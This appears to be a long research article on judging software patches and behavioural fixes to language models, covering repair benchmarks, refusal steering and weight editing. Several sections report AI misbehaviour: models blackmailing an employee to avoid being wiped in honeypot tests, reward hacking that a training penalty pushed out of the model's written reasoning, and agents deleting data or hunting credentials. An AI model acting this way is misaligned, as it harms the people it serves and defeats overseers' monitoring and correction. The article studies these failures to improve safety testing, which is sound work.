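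| Point, with evaluation off | Right result | Faulty program | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| (i, 1) | reject | reject | **accept** | reject |

Either patch fixes the user's problem. But CodeStory's patch fits the diagnosis that the check should not run when evaluation is off, whereas the real cause was that the check misinterpreted unevaluated expressions. The SWE-bench tests could not distinguish the two diagnoses because none of them required the check to reject a point while evaluation was off. Qi and colleagues found the same gap in the libtiff tests, which let through patches that removed the overflow check.

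Whether CodeStory's patch located the fault correctly depends on how finely one divides the program. Wang and colleagues conclude that it did not. The patch changes the same `if` statement as the developers' patch, so CodeStory found the right statement but not the right part of its condition. The developers could also have made their fix elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trace the error to what `im` returns, but the developers changed how the check uses that result and left `im` as it was.

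### Finding the place with wrong patches

Wrong patches can be quite good evidence of where a fault is. Kali, the tool that can only delete functionality, found plausible but wrong patches for 24 faults, and Qi and colleagues compared each patch with the developers' fix.

| Where Kali's wrong patch was | Faults |
|---|---|
| On a line that the developers also changed | 13 |
| Elsewhere in the same function, 10 to 119 lines away | 5 |
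| In a different function that affects or depends on the code the developers changed | 5 |
| No useful connection | 1 |

In two of the 13 cases, Kali deleted code that the developers' fix put inside an `if` statement. The deletion showed that the code should sometimes not run, and the developers had worked out when. In seven of the 13, the developers also changed code outside the function Kali patched, so even a patch on the right line showed only part of what needed fixing.

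These counts don't show how much the patches add to ordinary fault localization, which had already chosen the statements that Kali tried to change. Lou, Ghanbari and colleagues (2019), in *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?*, measured this directly. Their tool, ProFL, starts with a standard ranking of a Java program's methods (its named blocks of code), based on which tests execute them. It then runs PraPR, the repair tool that edits compiled code, and sorts every candidate patch into one of four groups, from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

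- *Clean fix*: at least one failing test now passes, and no passing test fails.
- *Noisy fix*: at least one failing test now passes, but at least one passing test fails.
- *No effect*: every test gives the same result as before.
- *Negative*: no failing test passes, and at least one passing test fails.

ProFL puts each method in the group of its best patch. It ranks the methods by group, and keeps their original order within each group.

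One example is a fault in a numerical equation-solving method in the Apache Commons Math library. The standard ranking put the faulty method fourth. PraPR could not write the correct patch, which replaces two formulas with longer calculations, but it found a plausible patch in the same method that replaced a variable in a later condition with an unrelated constant. This patch is useless as an explanation of the fault, although the patched program passes more than 3,000 tests. But no patch to the three higher-ranked methods made the failing test pass, so ProFL moved the faulty method to first place.

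A patch can help locate the fault even if it isn't plausible. For a fault in the Closure compiler, PraPR's best patch to the faulty method made two of three failing tests pass but broke about 400 others. Patches to the three methods originally ranked above it fixed none of the failing tests, so ProFL again ranked the faulty method first.

Lou and colleagues tested ProFL on 395 faults from Defects4J and on 192 from a later version.

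| Faults for which a faulty method ranked first | Original 395 | Further 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ranking, from test coverage | 117 | 59 |
| Best existing hybrid method | 132 | 65 |
| ProFL | 161 | 78 |

This is a clear improvement, but ProFL still put a faulty method first for only 41 per cent of the original faults. Lou and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the methods with a clean fix were faulty. A method with a clean fix is therefore much more likely to be faulty than one picked at random from the program, but a clean fix is far from proof. Ranking patches that fixed every failing test above those that fixed only some made almost no difference, perhaps because many faults have only one failing test.

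*Self-Boosted Automated Program Repair* (2021) describes this use of patch results as a way for repair tools to help with faults they cannot fix. It also uses the same information to decide which patches to try next.

Such patches may help a developer mainly by showing where the fault is. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) asked two groups of developers to repair faults in C programs and told both groups which line was defective. One group also received five patches to that line that had passed validation, one of them correct. This group produced no more correct patches than the other and was no faster. The developers focused on understanding the fault and how the patches related to the original code, which a list of passing patches did not explain.

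### Several correct fixes for one fault

There can be more than one good answer to what the fault was. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) collected the 177 correct patches mentioned earlier, which ten repair tools had written for Defects4J faults. Of the 45 that differed from the developers' fix, 33 made a different change in the same place, and 12 changed a different place. Nine of those 12 were in the same method, and the other three were elsewhere in the same class, the unit of code that contains the method.

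The greatest distance was 430 lines, for a fault in the charting library JFreeChart. When the program copied part of a data series, the copy kept the minimum and maximum of the whole series. The developers fixed this by clearing both values in the copying method. The repair tool SimFix instead changed the method that adds a data point, which the copying method calls, so that it recalculated both values from the data. One could say that the copying method failed to clear the old values or that the adding method was wrong to rely on them, and either description leads to a correct patch.

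The share of 45 in 177 probably understates how many correct alternatives exist. One tool, which contributed 26 of the patches, had been told exactly where to edit, so it had little chance of finding a fix elsewhere. The undergraduate reviewers also accepted only patches equivalent to the developers' fix, which rules out repairs that behave differently but acceptably. Patches that made a different change in a different place were mostly for faults with larger fixes, averaging 5.7 lines compared with 2.3 for the identical patches.

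### Defining a fault by what would improve the program

Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2017) point out in *What is a fault?* that if a program can be repaired in any of several places, calling one of them "the fault" assumes that the others are right. Their definition avoids this assumption by using relative correctness, which compares two programs instead of judging one on its own.

A program's competence domain is the set of inputs on which it does what the specification requires. A program P′ is *more correct* than P if its competence domain includes all of P's, and *strictly more correct* if it also includes at least one further input:

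CD(P) ⊂ CD(P′)

A part of a program is then a fault if replacing it can make the program strictly more correct. The part may be spread across several places.

Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, give the example of a loop that should add up the entries a[1] to a[N] of a list:

```
x = 0
i = 0
while i < N:
    x = x + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

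The loop adds a[0] to a[N−1] instead, so its result is right only when a[0] happens to equal a[N]. There are two ways to repair it:

- Start at 1 and continue while i < N + 1. Neither change is an improvement by itself, so the two together count as one fault.
- Leave the counter alone and add a[i+1] instead of a[i].

By the definition, this program has two faults, but either repair makes it completely correct. After one repair, the other place is no longer a fault. Making both repairs would break the program again, because it would then add a[2] to a[N+1]. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a theory of program repair*, describe two such faults as two opportunities to repair the program, not two repairs it needs. They also reject definitions that assume a single source in the code for each kind of wrong behaviour.

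With evaluation off, the faulty SymPy program correctly rejected (i, 1), though only because it rejected every numerical point in that mode. CodeStory's patch removes that input from the competence domain, so under the definition the patched program is not more correct and the patch does not count as removing a fault.

However, an incomplete fix can still satisfy the definition. Suppose a patch to the stock check adds an exception only for an order of 10 from a stock of 10. It repairs one input and breaks none, so the program becomes strictly more correct and the patch counts as removing a fault. Yet the shop still rejects an order of 4 from a stock of 4. Relative correctness is a good test of whether a patch has improved a program, but it doesn't show that the patch has removed the cause of the failure.

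### How much a pass should raise confidence in a diagnosis

Since a fault can have several correct fixes, a diagnosis can be right without matching the developers' own. Call it right if it correctly explains the failure and can lead to a correct patch. Suppose that a patch built on a right diagnosis always passes the tests, and that a patch built on a wrong one passes with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, a pass then changes the odds in favour of the diagnosis as follows:

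odds after the pass = odds before × 1/*q*

If the odds start even and *q* is 30 per cent, they become 1 to 0.3, a probability of 77 per cent. If *q* is 80 per cent, the probability rises only to 56 per cent. The table shows the result for other starting points.

| Probability before the pass | *q* = 5% | *q* = 30% | *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 45% | 24% |
| 50% | 95% | 77% | 56% |
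| 80% | 99% | 93% | 83% |

Kali's results show how much the starting odds matter. Kali in effect applies the same diagnosis to every fault: some code should not run. This led to a correct patch for 3 of the 105 faults. Kali also found a patch that passed for 24 of the other 102, so *q* was about 24 per cent. If the starting odds had been even, a pass would have raised the probability that the diagnosis was right to 81 per cent. But the starting odds were 3 to 102, and dividing by *q* makes them 3 to 24, which is a probability of 11 per cent.

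A patch based on a right diagnosis can still fail. The programmer may write it badly, or a test may check for a detail missing from the issue, as some SWE-bench tests do. If patches based on a right diagnosis pass with probability *r*, a pass multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by *r*/*q* instead of 1/*q*. With *r* at 90 per cent and *q* at 80 per cent, a pass raises the probability of a right diagnosis from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

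Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If someone with a wrong diagnosis can try *n* patches, and each passes independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at 30 per cent, three attempts raise this chance to 66 per cent, so an eventual pass raises a probability of 50 per cent to 60 per cent, compared with 77 per cent after a single attempt. With *q* at 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of a pass. Attempts are rarely independent in practice, but more attempts still make a pass weaker evidence, whether a search tool runs through thousands of candidates or a coding agent revises its patch until a test passes.

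### What makes a wrong diagnosis less likely to pass

Adding tests lowers *q* only if a patch built on a wrong diagnosis could fail them. The useless patch to the equation solver passed thousands of tests. In the SymPy case, *q* was close to 100 per cent for any diagnosis that led someone to switch the check off in that mode, and testing a thousand more points with real coordinates would not have lowered it. Testing the point (i, 1) reduces *q* to zero for those diagnoses, because a patch that switches off the check must accept the point and so fails the test.

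To find such an input, a developer can ask what else would be true if the diagnosis were wrong. If a check fires when it shouldn't, the obvious input to try is one on which it must fire. If the patch might only handle a special case, the developer can try an input that should fail for the same reason as the original but has different values, such as an order of 4 from a stock of 4.

Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili recommend testing a repair on inputs that the old program handled correctly, since a patch that removes a fault must preserve correct behavior on all of them. They also suggest counting separately the tests that both versions pass, those that only the new version passes and those that both fail, so that the patch isn't credited with what the old program could already do. Testing on inputs that the old program handled correctly lowers *q* for diagnoses that lead to deleting or bypassing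 code, but not for those that lead to incomplete fixes.

The source of the tests also matters. Wu and colleagues distinguish between hiding a test from the repair process and making it independent of the ideas behind the patch. Hiding both the test and its result until someone has chosen the final patch prevents repeated attempts from fitting the patch to the test. But it does not help if the test is based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch. If CodeStory had interpreted the issue to mean that unevaluated points should skip the check, it might have written a test that passes only if the program accepts (i, 1). Its own patch would pass that test, and the developers' patch would fail.

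A developer can also test a diagnosis without any patch. If unevaluated expressions caused the SymPy error, then `im(1)` should return an expression instead of 0 when evaluation is off, and Python should treat that expression as true. Both are easy to check in the faulty program. If the diagnosis is right, other code that uses `im` directly as a condition should also go wrong in this mode, even though the user never reported such a case.

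## Fixes to language models that hold only near the prompts they were made for

When a language model gives a bad answer, its developers usually have no faulty line of code to correct, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. They can still change the model and check whether the bad answer has gone, but, much as with a plausible patch, passing that check doesn't show that the fix works for other prompts.

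A *behavioural fix* is a change to a language model, its instructions or its filters that developers make to stop an observed kind of bad output. The *exposing prompts* are the prompts on which someone observed that output. There are five main kinds of fix:

- *Further training* gives the model examples of better answers, or rewards it for producing them, and adjusts the weights to match.
- *Weight editing* calculates a change to selected weights, usually to correct one fact or one answer.
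- *Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and alters activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt.
- *Added instructions* tell the model how to behave, in text that the developer puts before the user's prompt.
- *Filters* are separate programs that block bad prompts or answers.

Like a patch, a behavioural fix can leave part of the problem in place or spoil answers that were right before.

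### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

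A test like this is called a honeypot, because it gives the model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem. For most of their experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the average rate was 22 per cent.

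They first trained on data close to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, and a language model filtered out every response in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining examples, about 10,000, reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

Training on better responses to the same kind of scenario helped much more. The team generated these responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while the earlier ones had often just ignored the unethical option.

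| Data for the extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

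Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots themselves, but did not reduce it on a broader set of automated audits that Kutasov and colleagues had kept out of training. They consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

The data in the bottom row generalized better. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One prompt, for instance, asks for help arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Although the model has to act for itself in a honeypot, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of near copies. The resulting model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment.

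The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of the honeypot runs, only slightly less often than before training.

The team tried many datasets and compared them by their honeypot scores. Because those scores helped select the fix, the honeypots are not quite held-out tests for the advice data. The result on the broader assessment is therefore more convincing than the 1 per cent figure.

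### The diagnosis behind the fix

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was mainly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without any tasks in which the model uses tools and acts by itself. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation of that kind, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction often does.

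One can test this diagnosis without a fix. If the model is continuing a story about some AI, it should behave worse when the AI in the story isn't called Claude. It did so in a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, although it still misbehaved at a high rate when the AI was called Claude.

The diagnosis also led to fixes that did not resemble the honeypots. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved faster than they did without the descriptions.

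Two of Anthropic's released models show the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included honeypot-like scenarios, almost never blackmails anyone in the test. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the two models differ in many other ways.

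Kutasov and colleagues still recommend training directly on the failing cases for some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular trick. They object to it here because they regard the blackmail as a symptom of something broader. All of these results come from one company's models, and the team does not fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Thirty prompts around each failure

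The audits in the blackmail study covered many kinds of misbehaviour. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour much closer to the original failure. It collected 400 cases, 50 from each of eight openly available models, in which the model had answered a harmful request it should have refused. People checked by hand that each answer was harmful.

For each exposing prompt, a language model wrote 29 neighbours, which makes 30 prompts in all:

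- Twenty are harmful, namely the exposing prompt and 19 variants with the same intent but different wording, language, spelling or punctuation. A good fix makes the model refuse all of them.
- Ten are harmless. Five have the same form as the exposing prompt but a harmless purpose, and five use its key words in a harmless question. The model should still answer all of them.

Suppose the prompt that exposed the fault asks how to break into a neighbour's house. A harmless prompt of the same form might ask how to repaint a neighbour's house, and one with the same key words might ask how police investigate break-ins.

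Canesse and colleagues tested four kinds of activation steering, all of which push the model's activations along a direction associated with refusing. AST does this for every prompt, and CAST does it only when the activations match a certain pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to how harmful the prompt seems, while AlphaSteer learns the strength under a constraint meant to protect ordinary answers.

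Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts answered. A perfect fix would score 100 / 100, and a model that refused everything would score 100 / 0.

| | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
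| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

AST comes closest to deleting functionality, because it made Gemma refuse 72 per cent of the harmless prompts, up from about 1 per cent. With AdaSteer, Gemma refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than with AST and still answered most of the harmless ones. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen, but with it Gemma still failed to refuse a third of the harmful prompts and Llama refused a quarter of the harmless ones. No method was best on all four models.

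The top row shows that, without any fix, the models already refused between 18 and 40 per cent of the harmful prompts, although each set was built around a prompt that had produced a harmful answer. A small change of wording often brought back the refusal. A developer who tests a fix on a few rewordings may therefore be using prompts that the model already refused, like the coding agents whose checks would have passed on the faulty program.

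### Damage that a general test misses

Developers often check a fix for side effects with a general benchmark. Canesse and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 percentage points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. For Gemma, the falls were 0.52 and 22.0 points.

The reverse also happened, so neither test can replace the other. On Mistral, AdaSteer lowered the score on the harmless neighbours by only 3.2 points but lowered the MMLU score by 11.85 points. AlphaSteer had a similar effect on Mistral and Gemma.

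The kind of damage also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same form as the harmful one, and rarely refused those that shared its words. A set of harmless prompts based only on suspicious words would have missed most of these refusals.

These scores count only refusals. A harmless prompt that gets a poor answer still counts as answered, so the fixes may have done more damage than the table shows. An automatic classifier identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 92.6 per cent of a sample. Its mistakes were too few to explain differences as large as those between AST and AdaSteer.

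Further training can overreach in the same way. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, retrained a small Spanish-language security model that was supposed to call tools, for instance to run a command, but only wrote about them. The existing benchmark had missed this because it gave credit for mentioning a tool's name. After retraining, the model produced a well-formed call on 95.9 per cent of its training examples, up from 10.0 per cent. It passed 53.6 per cent of 238 tests on material outside those examples, though the two figures use different pass criteria. It also called tools when it shouldn't. When a prompt mentioned a command or a known vulnerability but needed no tool, the model answered without one only 17 per cent of the time.

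### Edited facts that turn up in the wrong answers

Weight editing usually has a narrower aim, such as replacing one outdated fact. Researchers describe a fact as a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, and an edit replaces *o* with a new object *o*\*. For example, an edit might change the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" from "Paris" to "Rome". The simplest check is to give the edited model the same prompt and see whether it answers "Rome".

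*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) used a benchmark called EVOKE to test what else such edits change. It has four tasks in which an overfitted model is likely to answer with the new object, even though that answer is wrong. One of them puts the edited fact in front of an unrelated question. Nearly every successfully edited model gave the new object a much higher probability on these tasks than it had before the edit. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model might answer "Rome" when asked who designed the tower.

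The problem was worst with methods that first locate the weights where a fact seems to be stored and then rewrite them. These methods tended to link the subject directly to the new object, whatever the question was about. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* suggests this happens because the methods train the model to produce the new object from the whole input sentence. Nothing in that training makes the model take the relation into account.

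Two other methods, FT-L and MEND, seemed to overfit less, but their edits often failed when the sentence was paraphrased, so the models had probably not learned the new fact properly. A low overfitting score is meaningful only if the edit also worked, because an edit that changes very little will do little harm.

AlphaEdit, a method from about the same time, is designed to limit the damage by allowing only changes that should leave a large body of existing knowledge untouched. Researchers have since compared it with methods for repairing models that write code.

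### Repairing the weights of code models

*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) borrows the procedure of program repair. Its method, STAR, looks for "buggy neurons", small groups of weights that contribute to a wrong token, and adjusts them until the right token is the most probable.

When STAR repaired several failures at once in StarCoder2-7B, the share of correct tokens rose from 81 to 99 per cent on a set of Python tasks and from 59 to 99 per cent on a set of shell commands. But STAR was tested on the same cases it had used for the repair, so these results show only that the model now handles the prompts that exposed the failures.

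In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues tested nine related cases and 14 unrelated ones after each repair. The first number in each cell measures how much the repair helped the related cases, and the second measures how well it preserved the unrelated ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. MINT is an older method that patches one neuron at a time, and SGD is ordinary training.

| | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder2-7B | OpenCoder-8B |
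|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0.007 / 0.993 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.001 / 1.000 |
| SGD | 0.988 / 0.039 | 0.959 / 0.336 | 0.904 / 0.525 |
| STAR | 0.925 / 0.114 | 0.929 / 0.683 | 0.378 / 0.891 |

MINT hardly affected anything except the case it repaired. SGD helped the related cases but disturbed the unrelated ones. STAR achieved a good balance on StarCoder2, but on CodeLlama it behaved much like SGD, and on OpenCoder it lost most of the benefit to related cases.

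Two cases count as "related" here if they have the same correct next token, even if the requests have nothing else in common. A high score therefore doesn't show that a repair still works when a request is reworded. It may even be a bad sign, if the model has become more likely to write that token everywhere.

One example suggests that this can happen. In a command for submitting a job to several computers, StarCoder2 wrote "script" in a file name where the correct word was "job". STAR corrected the file name, but the repaired model also wrote "job" earlier in the command, in place of the option "nodes", which it had got right before the repair.

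### A repair tested on different wording

Some of the same researchers later built ASTRA, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more strictly in *Mind the Gaps*. They studied the problem of models writing outdated code. When a new version of a library removes an option from a function, a model trained on the old version keeps using the option, and its code fails.

Each repair pairs a prompt, which describes the new version of the function and sets a task, with a correct solution. The test sets the same task in different words, without the description. The team then runs the model's code to see whether it works.

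ASTRA calculates its repair from logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. For each token in the correct solution, ASTRA finds the lead, which is the logit of the right token minus that of its strongest rival. If the lead is less than 5, ASTRA tries to raise it to 5. Changing what neuron *j* adds to the model's internal state by δ*w*<sub>*j*</sub> changes the lead at token *t* by roughly

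*k*<sub>*j*,*t*</sub> (*c*<sub>*t*</sub> · δ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *s*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *k*<sub>*j*,*t*</sub> is how active the neuron is at that point, *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the direction that favours the right token over its rival, and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is a scaling factor. ASTRA adds up these effects over the selected neurons and solves for the smallest change that gives every token the lead it needs. The calculation penalizes changes to neurons that are also active on unrelated prompts. Because the formula is only approximate, ASTRA repeats the process up to ten times.

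Across three models and two sets of tasks, in Python and Rust, the generated code passed its tests 66.7 per cent of the time after ASTRA repaired the models, 48.4 per cent after STAR did, and 20.1 per cent without a repair. On a third of the tasks, Gu and colleagues also reworded the prompt as a terse specification unlike any prompt used in the repair.

| Code that passed its tests | Original test wording | Terse specification |
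|---|---|---|
| No repair | 17.4% | 13.6% |
| Low-rank adaptation (a light form of training) | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| STAR | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| ASTRA | 64.7% | 70.9% |

None of the repairs depended heavily on one wording of the test. The specification named the function to use, which may have helped the repaired models, but this can't explain the whole result because the unrepaired models did worse with the specification.

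ASTRA fits each repair to four wordings of the prompt at once and requires the right token to lead its rival by 5. In separate variants, using only one wording lowered the pass rate by 6.5 percentage points, and reducing the required lead to 1 lowered it by 31.4 points. A lead of 1 makes the right token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. Either is enough to get the right token on the repair prompt, but a small lead can easily disappear when the context changes. Part of the loss may have another cause, since ASTRA calculates the leads while the model is given the correct solution, but in the test the model has to build on its own earlier tokens.

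The tests only reworded the task each model had been repaired on, so the same solution was still correct. They did not include a different task that needs the same function. A model that had memorized the solution would pass, so these results don't establish that one repair corrects the model's use of the function in general. Such a general correction is the main reason to repair the model.

To measure side effects, the team repaired the model on one ordinary programming problem at a time and compared its predictions on 32 others with the reference solutions. BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to those solutions, fell by 0.1 and 2.0 per cent on the two larger models with ASTRA. On the smallest model, it fell by 4.1 per cent with ASTRA and 10.8 per cent with AlphaEdit, even though AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing knowledge.

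These other problems were unrelated to the repair, so they resemble MMLU more than the harmless neighbours in PatchBench. A closer check would use a similar function that still has the removed option. Each repair also started from the original model, whereas a developer would want to keep earlier repairs. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that many edits in a row damage a model's general abilities, and they recommend a regression check before anyone accepts a repair.

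### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A fix can also change the evidence that developers use to look for the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

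Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

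If 26 per cent is a fair estimate of the increase in shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall in telltale words therefore greatly overstates even the decline in mentioned shortcuts. The model may have kept mentioning many of them in fewer or vaguer words.

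Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But a developer who judged that run by the model's reasoning alone would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when the solutions suggested that they had become more common.

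## How to judge a language model fix by the standards of patch assessment

Suppose an assistant that answers research questions sometimes cites articles that do not exist. Its developers collect 30 exposing prompts, change the assistant and run the prompts again. This time it invents nothing. In the terms of program repair they have a plausible patch, and at least three very different fixes could have produced it:

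- The *no-citation fix* is an added instruction never to cite anything.
- The *wording fix* is further training on reworded copies of the 30 prompts, each with a good answer. The assistant now behaves well on requests phrased like those, and as badly as before on others.
- The *lookup fix* makes the assistant search a library catalogue before it cites a source, and admit it when the search finds nothing.

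The no-citation fix deletes functionality, and the wording fix is incomplete. Two more groups of prompts are enough to tell the three apart.

| Prompts | Right behaviour | No-citation fix | Wording fix | Lookup fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 exposing prompts | no invented source | passes | passes | passes |
| Similar requests in other people's words | no invented source | passes | **fails** | passes |
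| Requests for well-known articles that exist | a correct citation | **fails** | passes | passes |

The no-citation fix stops the assistant from giving any source, so the assistant won't invent one even when other people word the requests. Asking for real articles exposes the problem immediately, because the assistant won't cite those either.

The lookup fix may still be wrong in ways these prompts don't reveal. If the catalogue is offline, the assistant might cite from memory and claim to have checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with that model, describes a test for this kind of failure. The model gets a task that would normally need a search but has no search tool, and OpenAI counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

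### Where the test prompts should come from

The prompts that exposed the problem correspond to the tests given to a repair tool. They show whether the fix does anything, and they belong in the regression suite afterwards, but passing them is weak evidence that the fix works on other prompts, because the developers kept working until it passed. Other prompts also stop being independent tests once their results influence which fix the developers choose.

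How the developers score the exposing prompts also matters, because the assistant might stop citing one non-existent article and start citing another. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which users reported a factual error. It scores new models on whether they repeat the reported error and, separately, on whether they make any error. Only the second score would detect the new false citation.

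Held-out prompts should come from someone who had no part in the diagnosis. If the developers believe that the assistant invents sources only on medical questions, they will write medical training examples and medical test prompts, and they won't find out if it also invents court cases. Who wrote the tests also mattered a great deal in the repair experiments. Good sources of prompts include ordinary users' requests and a separate team that knows what the assistant is for but not what went wrong.

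Language models can write test prompts in bulk, but it is hard to tell how independent those prompts are. OpenAI took half the prompts for its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. Canesse and colleagues had a second language model write a new set of neighbours for their harmful prompts, and their results stayed much the same. This suggests that the choice of generator had little effect on their results, although Wu and colleagues warn that different models may share training sources and interpretations.

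Testing the model on legitimate requests similar to those that caused the failure shows whether the fix has removed useful behavior. For the assistant, these could include requests for a famous article by title or requests to format a reference the user supplies. A handful is enough to catch the no-citation fix, which fails nearly all of them, but catching a fix that makes the assistant slightly too reluctant to cite would take many more.

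### Comparing the old and new versions

Running both versions on the same prompts is a form of differential testing, and it ensures that neither version gets harder prompts. Suppose the old and new versions give different verdicts on ten held-out prompts, and the new one is right on nine and the old one on the other. If the fix had made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version, and the new one would be right on nine or more only about 1 per cent of the time (11 chances in 1,024). Prompts on which both versions succeed or both fail don't show which is better.

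OpenAI did this on a large scale before releasing Astra. It took 54,218 tasks its staff had given its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra produce a new one. A monitoring model then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. But among less serious flags, Astra did worse in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials, which the total alone would not have shown.

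A difference between two versions is not always a fault. The new assistant may recommend a different article that is just as good, or a shorter list. Someone who knows the subject has to judge such cases, and some will stay undecided, as some patches do.

An automatic grader can handle the clear cases, but it may be a weak proxy. A program that checks only whether a cited article exists would accept a real but irrelevant article, much as the libtiff tests accepted garbled images. Graders also make mistakes. When Canesse and colleagues compared their classifier with human reviewers on 202 answers, it missed 11 of the 78 refusals.

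The tests used to judge a fix also need to be tested. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many candidate patches for the same task. In the best configuration, the tests detected the original fault and accepted the developers' fix on 59 per cent of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one on only 9 per cent of tasks. The second requirement is harder to meet with more patches, so the 9 per cent partly reflects how many the benchmark includes, but the gap between the two figures is still large.

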